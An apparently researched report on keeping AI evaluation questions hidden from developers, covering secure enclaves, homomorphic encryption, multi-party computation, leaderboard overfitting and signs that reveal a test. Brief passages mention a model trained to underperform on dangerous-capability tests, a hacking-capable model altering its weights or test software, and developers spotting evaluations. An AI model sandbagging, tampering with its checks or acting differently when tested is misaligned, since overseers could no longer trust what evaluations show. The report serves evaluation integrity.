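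"Frontier-class" is a generous description of a "Lite" model. Choosing this model probably made the pilot much easier, because it could run on one H100 chip. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so outsiders can infer that the uncompressed weights are probably smaller than that, unless Google kept some of them in the machine's ordinary memory. Developers may not want to reveal even this much about their largest models.

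### Did Google have "cryptographic guarantees" against itself?

Isaac and colleagues state that Google cannot see the evaluator's prompts, and that the parties can verify this cryptographically. Trask and colleagues also refer to "cryptographic guarantees". The enclave used cryptography to encrypt its memory and sign its reports, but the protection also depends on who controls the rest of the system, and Google controlled most of it in this pilot.

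An enclave works best when the cloud company has no stake in the result. Here, Google DeepMind made the model and Google Cloud ran the machine, and both are part of a company that wants Gemini to score well. However, Intel's processor encrypted the machine's memory, so Google couldn't simply read the prompts from it. To get them, Google would have needed help from Intel or Nvidia, a flaw in the hardware, or a weakness in the software around the enclave.

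Attestation was one such weakness, because Google's own services signed and verified the report. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that this makes Google part of the verification process and increases the trust placed in it. An evaluator that checks Intel's signature directly has to trust Intel, but if it accepts Google's word that the enclave is genuine, Google could vouch for a false one without Intel's help. The software included an Nvidia toolkit for checking the graphics chip, but Trask and colleagues don't say which checks AVERI made itself.

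AVERI also couldn't fully verify the enclave's operating system. Google publishes the source code and the expected hashes, and an outside body has validated the build process. But each build uses private signing keys, so nobody outside Google can compile the source and get an identical file. AVERI could therefore confirm that the enclave was running the version Google had published, but it had to trust that the build process had produced that version from the published source code.

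The redaction system also had a gap. Google's inference software contains some in-house versions of standard functions, and Trask and colleagues judged that replacing them all with open-source ones would take too much engineering work. AVERI therefore couldn't inspect all the code or check it against the list of permitted functions. An uninspected function might in theory have saved a copy of the questions. Google told AVERI about this, and AVERI accepted the arrangement. Redaction depends on hidden code being unable to send data out, and nobody outside Google could confirm this for some of its code.

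The evaluator also needs to know which model ran. The attestation report covers the software but not the weights, which the developer uploads later, so the developer could substitute a more cautious version of the model. The enclave could publish a hash of the weights, but an evaluator would have to compare it with a hash of the model that customers use. Trask and colleagues don't describe such a comparison in the pilot.

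Physical attacks are also a concern when the developer owns the building. Researchers have published attacks on enclaves, including some that require physical access to the machine. Intel and AMD have generally responded that their products don't promise to stop physical attacks. They can release updates to fix firmware flaws, and an evaluator can refuse machines without them. Trask and colleagues argued in a 2024 paper that earlier flaws helped enclaves on ordinary processors mature and gain public trust, but they noted that enclaves on graphics chips were still in public beta.

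This account comes mostly from people with a stake in the work. Half of the 30 people named on the technical report are Google staff. Trask is listed under both Google and OpenMined, and OpenMined lists Google among its early funders. Still, the report discloses the problems with attestation, builds and hidden code, and its section on future work includes plans to return to them.

The pilot gave strong protection against a careless developer, because questions inside the enclave couldn't end up in an ordinary log and then in a training set. A curious Google employee would have needed to defeat the enclave, which is much harder than opening a log file, and would have risked damaging a product that Google Cloud sells to other customers. But an evaluator that thinks Google itself might cheat would still be relying on Google's software and signature.

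One remedy is to run the enclave on a third party's cloud. The 2024 trial used Azure, which belonged to neither Anthropic nor the British institute. Its participants also noted that anyone could run the attestation service. But a developer might be reluctant to send its weights, even encrypted, to a competitor's data centre. The technical report doesn't explain why Google used its own cloud. An evaluator that doesn't trust any chip maker would need encryption that works without special hardware.

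### What the enclave costs in speed

Trask and colleagues report a loss of speed of under 5%. They took the figure from a 2023 post by Nvidia, which sells the chips, and did not measure it themselves.

Other researchers have measured it, with very different results. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026), from Mozilla's Anonym, used the same type of Google Cloud machine as the pilot. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025), from IBM and the University of Murcia, tested a machine that kept switching between models. Two other measurements come from companies that sell confidential computing. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) is mostly by researchers at Phala Network, and *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell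 GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) is from Confidential.ai.

| Measurement | What it tested | Reported cost of the enclave |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Two models on one H100 | Normal mode processed 17.7% and 21.1% more text in the same time |
| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues | Several models taking turns on one H100 | Normal mode did 45–70% more work in the same time |
| Zhu and colleagues | Various models on chips of the H100's generation | Under 7% for most queries, almost none for larger models |
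| Asad and Grunseid | Several models on up to eight newer B200 chips | 1–3% with tuned software, 30–40% with standard software |

Wang and colleagues describe the two figures as drops in speed, but calculated them relative to the slower, confidential run. The figures therefore show how much longer the same work takes, so a test that normally took an hour would take 11 to 13 minutes more. Relative to normal speed, the drops were about 15% and 17.5%. Wang and colleagues also switched off Secure Boot, a feature that lets a machine start only approved software, so they measured the speed of an enclave that lacked one of its usual protections.

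Much of the variation comes from how a processor controls a graphics chip. For each piece of text the model produces, the processor sends the chip a long series of instructions, which travel through an encrypted channel in confidential mode. Asad and Grunseid found that this made each instruction take about 12 microseconds longer. In their simulation of a model that needed about 181 instructions per step, confidential mode made each step take 2.4 times as long. When the software instead recorded the whole series once and replayed it with a single instruction, the steps took only 4% longer.

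A similar effect may explain why Zhu and colleagues found almost no overhead for larger models, while Wang and colleagues found a higher overhead for the larger of their two models. That model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion weights for each word fragment, so the chip finishes each step quickly and the extra time per instruction takes up a larger share of the step. Wang and colleagues note that two models aren't enough to show that size is the cause.

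Martínez Ibarra and colleagues got the worst results because the machine had to encrypt and decrypt a whole model every time it loaded one. An evaluator that loads one model and asks it thousands of questions has to do this only once. For most tests of written questions, an extra 20% of computing time would be a small burden compared with the benefit of keeping the questions private. It would matter more for tests in which a model works for hours on each task.

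### Looking inside a model in an enclave

An evaluator may also want to examine a model's internal activity, which developers rarely allow. Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has designed a system that lets evaluators do this inside an enclave without taking the weights away. Evaluators can, for example, record the model's activations (the numbers it produces at each layer) or alter them to see how its answers change. The system limits and monitors what data leaves the enclave.

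Pour Demain tested the idea with Tinfoil, a company that sells enclave services. The test ran GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion weights, on eight H200 chips, according to *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026), a post on Tinfoil's website. The evaluators used vllm-lens, a tool from the UK's AI Security Institute that copies a model's activations while the model runs. The post names no developer that took part, so this was a test of the technology rather than an audit in which both sides had secrets to protect.

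With the tool attached, the enclave slowed the model by 33% to 38%, compared with 5% to 7% in ordinary use. The tool can't copy the activations while the graphics chip replays recorded instructions, so the software has to send every instruction separately. McCann-Sayles and Verma checked this by switching off recording without attaching the tool, and still found a 33% slowdown. They think the tool could leave recording on for the layers an evaluator isn't examining, but they haven't built this yet.

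In one set of timings, switching off the recording and attaching the tool made the model take about 3.5 times as long as in normal use, even without an enclave. With the enclave, it took nearly five times as long. Most of the delay therefore comes from looking inside the model, which would slow it on any machine.

McCann-Sayles and Verma also claim that auditors can know they are testing the correct weights. As in the Google pilot, that would require proof that customers use the same weights.

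### Models that need many chips

Enclaves have improved quickly since April 2025, when *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* noted that confidential mode on graphics chips didn't yet support work spread over several chips. A year later, Asad and Grunseid tested it on eight B200 chips in one machine. These chips encrypt the data they send one another, and the more they send, the more they slow down. A model with 229 billion weights ran about 1.5% slower on four chips and about 3% slower on eight.

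Each of these chips has 183 gigabytes of usable memory, so the eight together have about 1,460. That is enough for the 800 gigabytes of weights in a model the size of DeepSeek V4 Pro, with plenty left for the values the model computes as it runs. An evaluator could probably test such a model on a single machine, though it might run more slowly than it does for the developer's customers.

Trask and colleagues expect the largest models to need enclaves that span many machines, and plan to work on this next. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure transfers between machines, but expect them to be harder to do efficiently in confidential mode. Participants in the 2024 trial also warned that the timing of messages between chips in a large cluster could reveal information about the model.

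Trask and colleagues also speculate that enclaves could help test models that are skilled at hacking, because if a model tried to alter its weights or the software testing it, the enclave's hash would no longer match and the machine would stop. This seems too optimistic. The enclave they describe measures each layer of software as it loads, so a later change wouldn't alter the hash unless the software kept remeasuring itself. They give an example of this problem themselves, in which an administrator logs in and changes the code after the enclave has issued its report.

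### The work of agreeing

Trask and colleagues now consider legal agreements and code review a bigger obstacle than computing speed. Someone at each organisation has to understand the other's code, decide whether the redactions are acceptable and get permission from lawyers and security staff. Any change to the software changes its hash, so the parties have to approve the new version. A developer that updates its inference software every week would have to freeze one version for the test or keep asking for approval.

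*Designing for Secure Enclave Collaboration*, a case study by a designer who had led work on an earlier OpenMined platform, reaches a similar conclusion. Between 2021 and 2023, the designer interviewed and ran workshops with staff from AI companies, nonprofits and universities, and with policy advisers. Participants were interested in enclaves but struggled to work out what the technical guarantees meant for their organisations. The designer sketched screens on which each party could discuss a proposed test, follow its progress without seeing the secret files, and veto it. These sketches later informed the 2024 trial.

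Participants in that trial wanted something like a web browser's lock icon, which shows that a connection is secure without displaying the certificates. Trask and colleagues have adopted this as a long-term goal. Such an icon would save a great deal of time but could hide important details. A browser's lock shows that the connection is encrypted, but not what the website does with the data. In the Google pilot, an evaluator would have wanted to know that Google was verifying its own enclave, and a simple icon might not have shown this.

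Common standards could reduce the work by letting organisations reuse one another's reviews. CAISI, the American government's AI testing office, signed a research agreement with OpenMined in March 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), they will study ways to run evaluations when the data, model or benchmark must stay confidential, and the results will feed into voluntary standards. The announcement gives no timetable and doesn't name a developer whose model they will test. CAISI has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

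### Hardware that rival governments could trust

A government may not want to rely on an enclave if it distrusts the chip's manufacturer or the country where the data centre is. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, which the British research agency ARIA commissioned, proposes hardware for this situation. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second "guarantee processor" that could monitor and encrypt everything going in and out. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its secrets, including the key it uses to sign reports. It could also destroy the chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

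The design would be open source, so governments could inspect the parts that Intel and AMD now keep closed. The enclosure would protect against physical attacks by the data centre's owner. Two rival countries could use these devices to prove to each other that a model had scored below an agreed limit on a test of dangerous capabilities, without revealing the model. They could also set the devices to stop the training of any model that exceeded the limit.

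Nobody has built a device that meets these requirements. The proposal's backers are confident that some version is feasible, but admit that several technical problems remain and that early versions may be less secure. The devices might stop working unless updated every few months, so whoever controlled the updates could weaken the protections. The proposal would let participants choose who controls the rules, from the chip's owner alone to a group of governments.

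Even perfect hardware couldn't show that a low score reflected the model's full ability, because the developer might have trained the model to underperform. The devices might be able to check that no such training took place, but according to the proposal, this would be very difficult without revealing how the developer trained the model.

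## Can encryption hide a question from the computer that answers it?

An enclave has to decrypt the questions before the model can read them, so the evaluator must trust the company that made the chip. Two kinds of cryptography remove that requirement. In homomorphic encryption, the developer's computer calculates directly on the encrypted question and produces an encrypted answer that only the evaluator can read. In secure multi-party computation, the evaluator and the developer each hold one random-looking part of every number and calculate the answer together.

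Both methods now work on language models with 7 or 8 billion weights, which are small by current standards, but they are very slow. In *SoK*, a survey of 20 homomorphic systems, Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues (2026) estimate that encrypted computing is roughly 10,000 times slower than ordinary computing.

### Adding and multiplying hidden numbers

Suppose the evaluator wants the developer to add 3 and 2 without learning either number. In a toy version of homomorphic encryption, the evaluator chooses a secret key, say 1,009. To encrypt a digit, it takes a random multiple of the key, adds a small random multiple of 10, and adds the digit:

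- 3 becomes (57 × 1,009) + 20 + 3 = 57,536.
- 2 becomes (84 × 1,009) + 10 + 2 = 84,768.

To decrypt a number, the evaluator divides it by 1,009 and reads the last digit of the remainder. Dividing 57,536 by 1,009 leaves 23, so the original number was 3.

The developer sees only 57,536 and 84,768. It adds them and returns 142,304. The evaluator divides that by 1,009, gets a remainder of 35, and reads the last digit, 5. The developer can also multiply the two numbers to get 4,877,211,648. Dividing that by 1,009 leaves a remainder of 276, whose last digit is 6. A real scheme uses far larger numbers, because anyone could find a four-digit key by trying them all.

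The developer can also multiply a hidden number by one of its own. Four times 57,536 leaves a remainder of 92, whose last digit, 2, is also the last digit of 4 × 3. A language model mostly multiplies numbers from the input by its weights and adds up the results, so the developer can keep the weights unencrypted on its own servers while the question stays hidden.

The small multiples of 10 are called noise. Without them, every encrypted zero would be an exact multiple of the key, and the developer could find the key by looking for a common factor. But noise grows with each calculation, especially with multiplication. If the developer multiplies the product by the encrypted 2 again, the remainder should be 276 × 12 = 3,312. That is more than the key, so the evaluator gets a remainder of 285 and reads a 5 instead of the correct last digit, which is 2 because 3 × 2 × 2 = 12.

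The developer therefore has to reduce the noise periodically, in a step called bootstrapping. It runs the decryption procedure while everything is still encrypted, using an encrypted copy of the evaluator's key. The result is a fresh encryption of the same number with less noise, and the developer learns neither the number nor the key. This assumes that it is safe to publish a key encrypted under itself.

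Most of the recent systems for language models use a scheme called CKKS, which handles approximate decimals and packs thousands of them into one encrypted object. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026) describes a CKKS system that can do 13 multiplications in a row before it needs another bootstrap. Each bootstrap takes about 0.37 seconds on an Nvidia H100 chip. Producing one token with GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with about 124 million weights, takes 544 seconds, and its 1,072 bootstraps account for roughly 395 of them.

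The evaluator could publish a score, but it also should not give the developer the raw decrypted numbers. In a known attack on approximate schemes such as CKKS, the server recovers the key from decrypted results that the client sends back.

### Steps that need more than adding and multiplying

A transformer, the usual design for a language model, also has non-linear steps, which addition and multiplication can't perform exactly. In its attention step, for example, the model scores how relevant each earlier token is to the current one. A function called softmax then uses exponentials and division to turn the scores into proportions that add up to 1.

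The developer has to replace these functions with polynomials, which need only adding and multiplying. For example, 1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6 is close to the exponential of x when x is small. At x = 0.5 it gives 1.646, and the true value is 1.649. But at x = 5 it gives 39 instead of 148. Adding more terms makes the polynomial accurate over a wider range, but takes more multiplications and so more bootstraps.

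Some of a language model's internal values are much larger than the rest, and every polynomial has to cover a range that includes them. *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) reduces these extremes by adding special tokens at the start of the input and by mathematically rotating the internal values, which spreads a large value over many positions.

Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, chose their ranges by calibrating on sample text and adding safety margins. They found similar ranges for two collections of ordinary text, but caution that some inputs may still fall outside them. Safety tests often use strange text designed to get around a model's refusals. If such a prompt pushed a value out of range, the model might produce nonsense, which the evaluator could mistake for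 a refusal.

Good approximations seem to do little harm on ordinary text. In *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026), Llama-3-8B recognised paraphrases with 71.6% accuracy when its non-linear steps were approximated, compared with 71.3% for the original. Cruder methods can badly damage a model. *ROSETTA* (Yu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier system more than doubled perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, while its own method raised it by 1.4%.

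Yu, Ding and colleagues combine CKKS with a second scheme, TFHE, which looks up one value at a time in a table. For a softmax over 1,024 numbers, CKKS alone took 44.1 seconds and TFHE alone took 57.9. Using CKKS for the exponentials and TFHE for the division took 22.2 seconds.

An evaluator should also ask how much an encrypted system changes the original model. According to Al Badawi and colleagues, only a fifth of the systems they surveyed encrypted the whole prompt and ran a standard model without retraining it or replacing parts. The others may be good enough for a customer who wants private answers, but an evaluator needs results that apply to the model the developer sells.

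Hiding the question also forces the developer's computer to do work it would normally skip. The computer must not learn which token the model picks next, so Kanpak and Unat's system processes the whole vocabulary each time. Alternatively, the computer could send the encrypted scores for all tokens to the client, in this case the evaluator, which would decrypt them, pick a token and send it back encrypted. Kanpak and Unat reject this because the client has to stay online for hours and the developer's computer saves only 2.2% of its time. Staying online would be a small burden for an evaluator, which has its own computers and is waiting for the results anyway.

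### Splitting each number between two computers

Secure multi-party computation hides a number by splitting it. Suppose the question contains the number 37. The evaluator picks a random number below 1,000, say 612, and keeps it. It sends the developer 425, because 612 + 425 = 1,037 and both sides use only the last three digits. The developer learns nothing from the 425, since the original number could be anything from 0 to 999.

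To add two hidden numbers, each side adds its own shares, and neither has to send anything. Multiplication is harder. To multiply the evaluator's 37 by the developer's secret weight, 5, the two sides need shares, prepared in advance, of two random numbers, a and b, and of their product, c. Suppose a is 20, b is 8 and c is 160, though neither side knows these values.

1. Each side sends the other its shares of 37 − a and 5 − b. Both now know that these are 17 and −3, which reveal nothing because a and b are random.
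2. The product equals c + 17b − 3a + (17 × −3). Each side works out its own share of this from its shares of a, b and c.
3. The two shares add up to 160 + 136 − 60 − 51 = 185, which is 37 × 5.

The two sides therefore have to exchange messages to multiply, and must use new random numbers each time. They can mask a whole table of numbers at once, so even the large multiplications in a transformer add fairly little overhead. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) attributes most of the remaining overhead to the non-linear steps and to rescaling. Rescaling is needed because the computers store decimals as whole numbers. If they store 1.5 and 2.5 as 150 and 250, the product is 37,500, and they have to cut it back to 375. Neither side can simply drop the last two digits, because it has only a share of the number.

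The non-linear steps need comparisons, such as whether a hidden number is above some threshold, and the two computers have to exchange messages for each one. These messages add up quickly. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each, so writing a token after 1,000 earlier ones takes about a million exponentials for softmax alone. Another non-linear function acts on about 459,000 numbers per token.

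Ma and colleagues use function secret sharing to reduce this traffic. The two computers reveal each hidden number with a random mask added, then use keys prepared in advance to work out shares of the result. They can use each mask only once, because if two numbers with the same mask appeared as 45 and 52, anyone could tell they differed by 7. On small models, the system ran 1.24 to 1.5 times as fast as Sigma, the previous best of its kind, and sent 9% to 16% less data during the calculation.

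These protocols require that the two computers not collude. This is a serious concern for an ordinary customer, whose provider might control both, but much less so in an AI test, where the evaluator can run one computer and the developer the other. However, if the developer alone prepared the random numbers and keys, it would know the masks and could recover the questions. The two sides would need a trusted third party or more cryptography to prepare them.

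### How long would a 400-question test take?

*PUMA* (2023) described a multi-party system that ran LLaMA-7B, which has 7 billion weights, at about five minutes per token. At that rate, a test with 400 questions and 1,000-token replies would require 400,000 tokens and take nearly four years to run sequentially. BumbleBee, another system of that generation, took about eight minutes per token on ordinary processors, according to *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026).

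Homomorphic systems have since exceeded that rate for models of about the same size. At the fastest reported rate, 33 seconds per token, the test would take about five months.

| Measurement | Model | Hardware | Time per output token | Time for 400,000 tokens in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | Eight RTX 4090 chips | 33 seconds | 153 days |
| Yu, Soto and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | One A100 chip | 97 seconds | 447 days |
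| Kanpak and Unat | GPT-2 small | One H100 chip | 544 seconds | 6.9 years |

Only Kanpak and Unat ran the whole process of generating text, including choosing each token under encryption. Park and colleagues timed one of the model's 32 layers and multiplied by 32. They also encrypted only the last 128 tokens of the input and left out the step that chooses the next token. Yu, Soto and colleagues added up separate timings of the model's parts. Their encoded weights take up hundreds of gigabytes, and the A100 has only 80 gigabytes of memory, so a real run on one chip could be slower than the table suggests.

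Kanpak and Unat also estimate that bootstraps would take their own system about 26 minutes for each token from Llama-3-8B. Yu, Ding and colleagues report that ROSETTA writes text 1.5 to 2.1 times as fast as Cachemir, the system in the table's second row. The differences between systems are too large for an evaluator to plan a test around any one of these figures.

Eight A100 chips, each working on a different question, could finish the test in about 56 days at Yu, Soto and colleagues' rate, much faster than Park and colleagues' eight chips working together. If an A100 rents for $2 an hour, the test would cost about $21,000, which an institute could afford for an important test of a small model.

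Tests with very short answers are already practical. In a multiple-choice test, the model writes only one letter, so the computer processes each question once. Fan and colleagues took 366 seconds to run 128 encrypted tokens through Llama-3-8B on one H100, so 400 questions would take about 41 hours. Park and colleagues' system takes 85 seconds to process the input, or about nine and a half hours for 400 questions. It also accepts thousands of unencrypted tokens before the encrypted ones, so the evaluator could leave its standard instructions unencrypted and encrypt only the question. However, 128 tokens is only about 100 words, and these times don't include the long reasoning that many current models do before they answer.

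The time for this first pass has fallen quickly. An earlier system, THOR, took about ten minutes for BERT-base, a small model that processes text but doesn't generate it. *Cerium* (2025) reports 8.8 seconds for the same model, using several chips, and 43 seconds for Llama-3-8B's first pass. Park and colleagues cite 134 to 295 seconds for what seems to be an earlier version of the Llama result.

Frontier models are much larger. If computing time grew in proportion to the number of weights, a model the size of DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion weights, would need more than five hours per token on one A100, and the 400-question test would take about 245 years of chip time. Many large models save time by using only some of their weights for each token. Encryption would probably remove that saving, because the developer's computer must not learn which weights are needed for the question and so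 would have to use them all.

### Whom the two sides have to trust

*TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) describes a platform, built by a team at Microsoft Research India, for running tests whose questions stay hidden from the developer. The paper cites a survey which found that researchers may have exposed 4.7 million test items to OpenAI's models through interfaces whose terms didn't rule out training on those items. The platform supports several arrangements, which differ in whom the evaluator and developer trust. If the model's weights are public, the evaluator can run the test itself. For a closed model, there are four options.

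| Whom the two sides trust | Who could read the questions | Time per sample, Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| The developer, through its API | The developer | Not measured |
| A third party that runs the test | The third party | 0.0530 seconds |
| The maker of an enclave | Nobody, if the hardware works | 0.0535 seconds |
| Cryptography alone | Nobody, if both sides follow the protocol | 12.27 seconds |

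Rajore and colleagues measured the enclave's effect on running time as an increase of about 1%, which is at the low end of what other researchers have found. They timed only ten samples of 100 tokens each. For the cryptographic option, they used Sigma, the system that Ma and colleagues later improved on. Sigma ran on two H100 machines, one for the model's owner and one for the test's owner, and took about 230 times as long as the ordinary run.

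Rajore and colleagues call this overhead "tractable", which is fair for Lambada, the test they chose. It has 5,153 passages, and the model only has to predict the last word of each. The full test would take about 18 hours with cryptography and less than five minutes without it. If each of the 400,000 tokens in the 400-question test took as long as one Lambada passage, that test would take 57 days. A system that reused its earlier calculations might be faster, but they didn't time long answers.

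The network could be a bigger obstacle than the chips. Sigma sent about 39 gigabytes for every Lambada sample, or 199,000 gigabytes for the whole test. Rajore and colleagues' machines had a 24-gigabit-per-second connection. Over a 1-gigabit-per-second connection between an institute and a developer, sending one sample's data would take about five minutes.

"Cryptography alone" still requires some trust. Sigma protects against a developer that tries to learn what it can from the data it receives, but like most of the fastest systems, it assumes that both sides run the agreed program correctly. A developer could therefore cheat by putting a more cautious model into the calculation. Rajore and colleagues note that other protocols don't need this assumption but are less efficient. Sigma also requires both sides to know the model's architecture, which developers usually keep secret, because the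 evaluator's computer performs half the calculation. Rajore and colleagues don't mention the work of preparing the random numbers, so the 12.27 seconds may leave it out.

Homomorphic encryption has the same weakness against cheating. Fan and colleagues assume that the server follows the protocol, and they do not try to protect the model's weights from the client. A developer with a secret model would want stronger protection, since the evaluator receives the results.

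### Zero-knowledge proofs and Hashmarks

Zero-knowledge proofs can help guard against a cheating developer, but they don't hide the questions. In a typical scheme, the developer publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of its weights. It then runs the model on the test and produces a proof that the score came from the weights with that fingerprint. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights. As with an enclave, the evaluator would also need proof that customers use the same weights.

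The developer has to run the model to produce the proof, so it normally needs the questions in readable form. This is true of both audit schemes that Bucknall and colleagues examined, published in 2024 by South and colleagues and by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues. A proof also can't easily establish that nobody kept a copy, because the developer could perform the proven calculation and still save the questions. Bucknall and colleagues knew of no work that used cryptography to prove that an API's operator wasn't logging an evaluator's questions.

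In principle, a developer could run the model on encrypted questions and also prove that it had used the right weights. This would protect the questions from a cheating developer as well as a curious one, but the proof would add more computation to a calculation that is already about 10,000 times too slow.

Bricman's *Hashmarks* (2023) publishes the questions and hides only the answers, so the phrase "privacy-preserving benchmarks" in its subtitle is easy to misread. The test's creator publishes a hash of each correct answer. Anyone can ask a model the question, hash its reply and check whether the two hashes match. A reader can't work backwards from the hash to the answer.

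Hashing the answers is useful when the answers are the dangerous part. A test about nerve agents could ask which chemical to use in a certain step without revealing the answer to its readers. But this works only if the answer is hard to guess. For a multiple-choice question, anyone can hash all four options and see which matches. If the answer is one of 100,000 known chemicals, a laptop could try them all almost instantly, unless the test's creator used a deliberately slow hash. The model's reply also has to match the expected answer exactly, so the method doesn't suit essays or computer programs.

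A developer can still study every question in a hashmark, a benchmark published with hashed answers, and hire experts to answer them. OpenAI could do the same with the 50 FrontierMath problems whose solutions Epoch AI withheld.

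## What still leaks when the questions are hidden?

Enclaves and encryption hide the evaluator's questions (input privacy) but not what the results reveal about them (output privacy). Someone has to receive a result, and the developer usually learns at least the score. One score reveals very little, since a test of 400 questions has only 401 possible scores. But a developer that can submit many versions of its model and see every score can fit the model to the hidden test without reading any of the questions.

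### Fitting a hidden test through its scores

Contestants on Kaggle can typically see the test questions but not the correct answers. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe how a contestant could cheat by submitting many sets of random guesses, discarding every set that scores below half, and then answering each question the way most of the remaining sets did. Each remaining set was slightly lucky, and the majority vote combines these small advantages into a higher score.

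A developer could raise its score on questions it can't see if it learns the score of each version it submits. Suppose the hidden test has 400 true-or-false questions. The developer submits 100 versions of its model, each of which guesses by applying some arbitrary rule to the question's wording. About half of them score 50% or more, and those average about 52%. A final version that applies all the rules from that half and takes the majority answer would score about 61%, though it would get only 50% on new questions. If the developer started with 400 versions, the final one would score about 71%.

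Blum and Hardt prove that the gain from this attack grows at least in proportion to √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n the number of questions, so quadrupling the submissions roughly doubles the gain. In their simulation of the attack on 4,000 hidden answers, the error of an ordinary leaderboard grew rapidly with the number of submissions.

No developer would enter a model that only guesses, but using a hidden test as a validation set has a milder version of the same effect. The effect may often be small. Blum and Hardt also examined 1,785 entries that 200 teams had submitted to a Kaggle contest on predicting photo quality, and found little overfitting. They suggest this can happen when contestants use the scores only to check whether a new entry clearly beats their last one. But those teams averaged only about nine entries each, and an AI developer with a release at stake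 might submit many more if the evaluator allowed it.

### The best of 27 equal versions

A developer can also gain without adjusting anything by submitting several versions and publicising the best. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions of Meta's models on Chatbot Arena.

Suppose each of the 27 versions would get exactly half of all possible questions right. On a test of 400 questions, the standard error of each score is 2.5 percentage points. The highest of 27 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.0 standard deviations above the mean. The highest-scoring version will score about 55% on average, 5 points above its true ability.

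| Equally able versions submitted | Average excess of the best score, 400 questions | Average excess, 1,600 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 3 | 2.1 points | 1.1 points |
| 10 | 3.8 points | 1.9 points |
| 27 | 5.0 points | 2.5 points |
| 100 | 6.3 points | 3.1 points |

These figures hold only if the versions' errors are independent. Versions of one model share most of their training, so they tend to get the same questions right. If the correlation between their scores is ρ, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). At a correlation of 0.75, the best of 27 scores would be only 2.5 points too high.

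An evaluator can remove this excess by testing the chosen version once more on new questions, where its luck won't carry over. Kaggle did this in the photo contest, using 3,600 test items for the ranking that contestants saw during the contest and another 8,400 for the final ranking.

### The Ladder mechanism

Blum and Hardt propose a rule, the Ladder mechanism, that limits how much a developer can learn from repeated scores. The evaluator chooses a margin, η, and publishes a new score only if it beats the best published score by more than η. Otherwise, the evaluator repeats the old best score. The evaluator rounds each new score to the nearest multiple of η before publishing it.

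For example, suppose the margin is 5 points and the best published score is 50%. The developer submits four versions, which score 53%, 54.5%, 56.5% and 58%. The evaluator responds to the first two with "50%". The third exceeds 55%, so the evaluator publishes 55%. The fourth doesn't exceed 60%, so the evaluator repeats "55%". The developer never learns that the second version did better than the first, or the fourth better than the third.

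Blum and Hardt measure a leaderboard's error by comparing the published score with the true ability of the best version submitted so far, and taking the largest gap that occurs at any point. With a suitable margin, the Ladder's error is, with high probability, at most on the order of

(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

The cube root comes from a trade-off in choosing the margin η. Each published improvement is at least η, so the score can change only about 1/η times. A larger margin therefore gives the developer fewer chances to learn from the score, but it also makes the score less accurate. Balancing these two effects gives a margin whose cube is roughly log(kn)/n.

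The bound grows slowly with the number of submissions. On a 400-question test, going from 27 to 2,700 submissions raises it by only about 14%, while the error of an ordinary leaderboard could grow tenfold under the attack. Blum and Hardt also prove that, for k submissions and n questions, no rule can have a worst-case error smaller than the order of √(log(k)/n). *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) narrows the gap between the two bounds with a randomised version of the Ladder, whose error shrinks roughly as 1/n^0.4 instead of 1/n^(1/3).

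For a test of ordinary size, the guarantee is too weak to be useful. With 400 questions and 27 submissions, Blum and Hardt's full inequality gives an error of up to about 42 points at 95% confidence, even with the best choice of margin. With 100,000 questions, the figure is still about 7 points. The guarantee has to hold against any strategy, but in the simulated attack the Ladder's scores were only slightly biased.

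That simulation used a version of the Ladder that calculates its margin from the results, as one standard error of the difference between the new version and the previous best. Suppose the two versions differ on 40 of the 400 questions, with the new one right on 25 of those and the previous best right on 15. The new version leads by 10 questions, or 2.5 points. That is more than the standard error of about 1.6 points, so the evaluator publishes the new score. Blum and Hardt reran the photo contest under this rule and got nearly the same ranking as Kaggle's, so the rule did little harm to honest contestants.

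The Ladder doesn't prevent a lucky score. If the first of the 27 equal versions gets a published score of 50% and the margin is 5 points, there is about a 40% chance that one of the other 26 will clear that margin. The Ladder also works less well if one developer can enter under several names. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of questions needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. An evaluator should therefore count all of a developer's versions together, whatever names it enters them under.

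### Signs that a question is part of a test

A developer that can't read the questions, or has promised not to, may still be able to tell that a test is under way. On an ordinary API, several things besides the text can identify an evaluator.

| Clue | What a test can look like | How an evaluator could disguise it |
|---|---|---|
| Account | A known institute's name, payment details or internet address | Use an account that doesn't name the evaluator |
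| Timing | A burst of requests on the day of a release, or at the same hour every week | Send questions at irregular times |
| Volume | Hundreds of requests, then silence, or the same question ten times over | Spread the questions over weeks and several accounts |
| Length and format | The same instructions before every question, and one-letter answers | Vary the instructions and the form of the answer |
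| Topic | Hundreds of questions about viruses from one customer | Mix in questions on other subjects |

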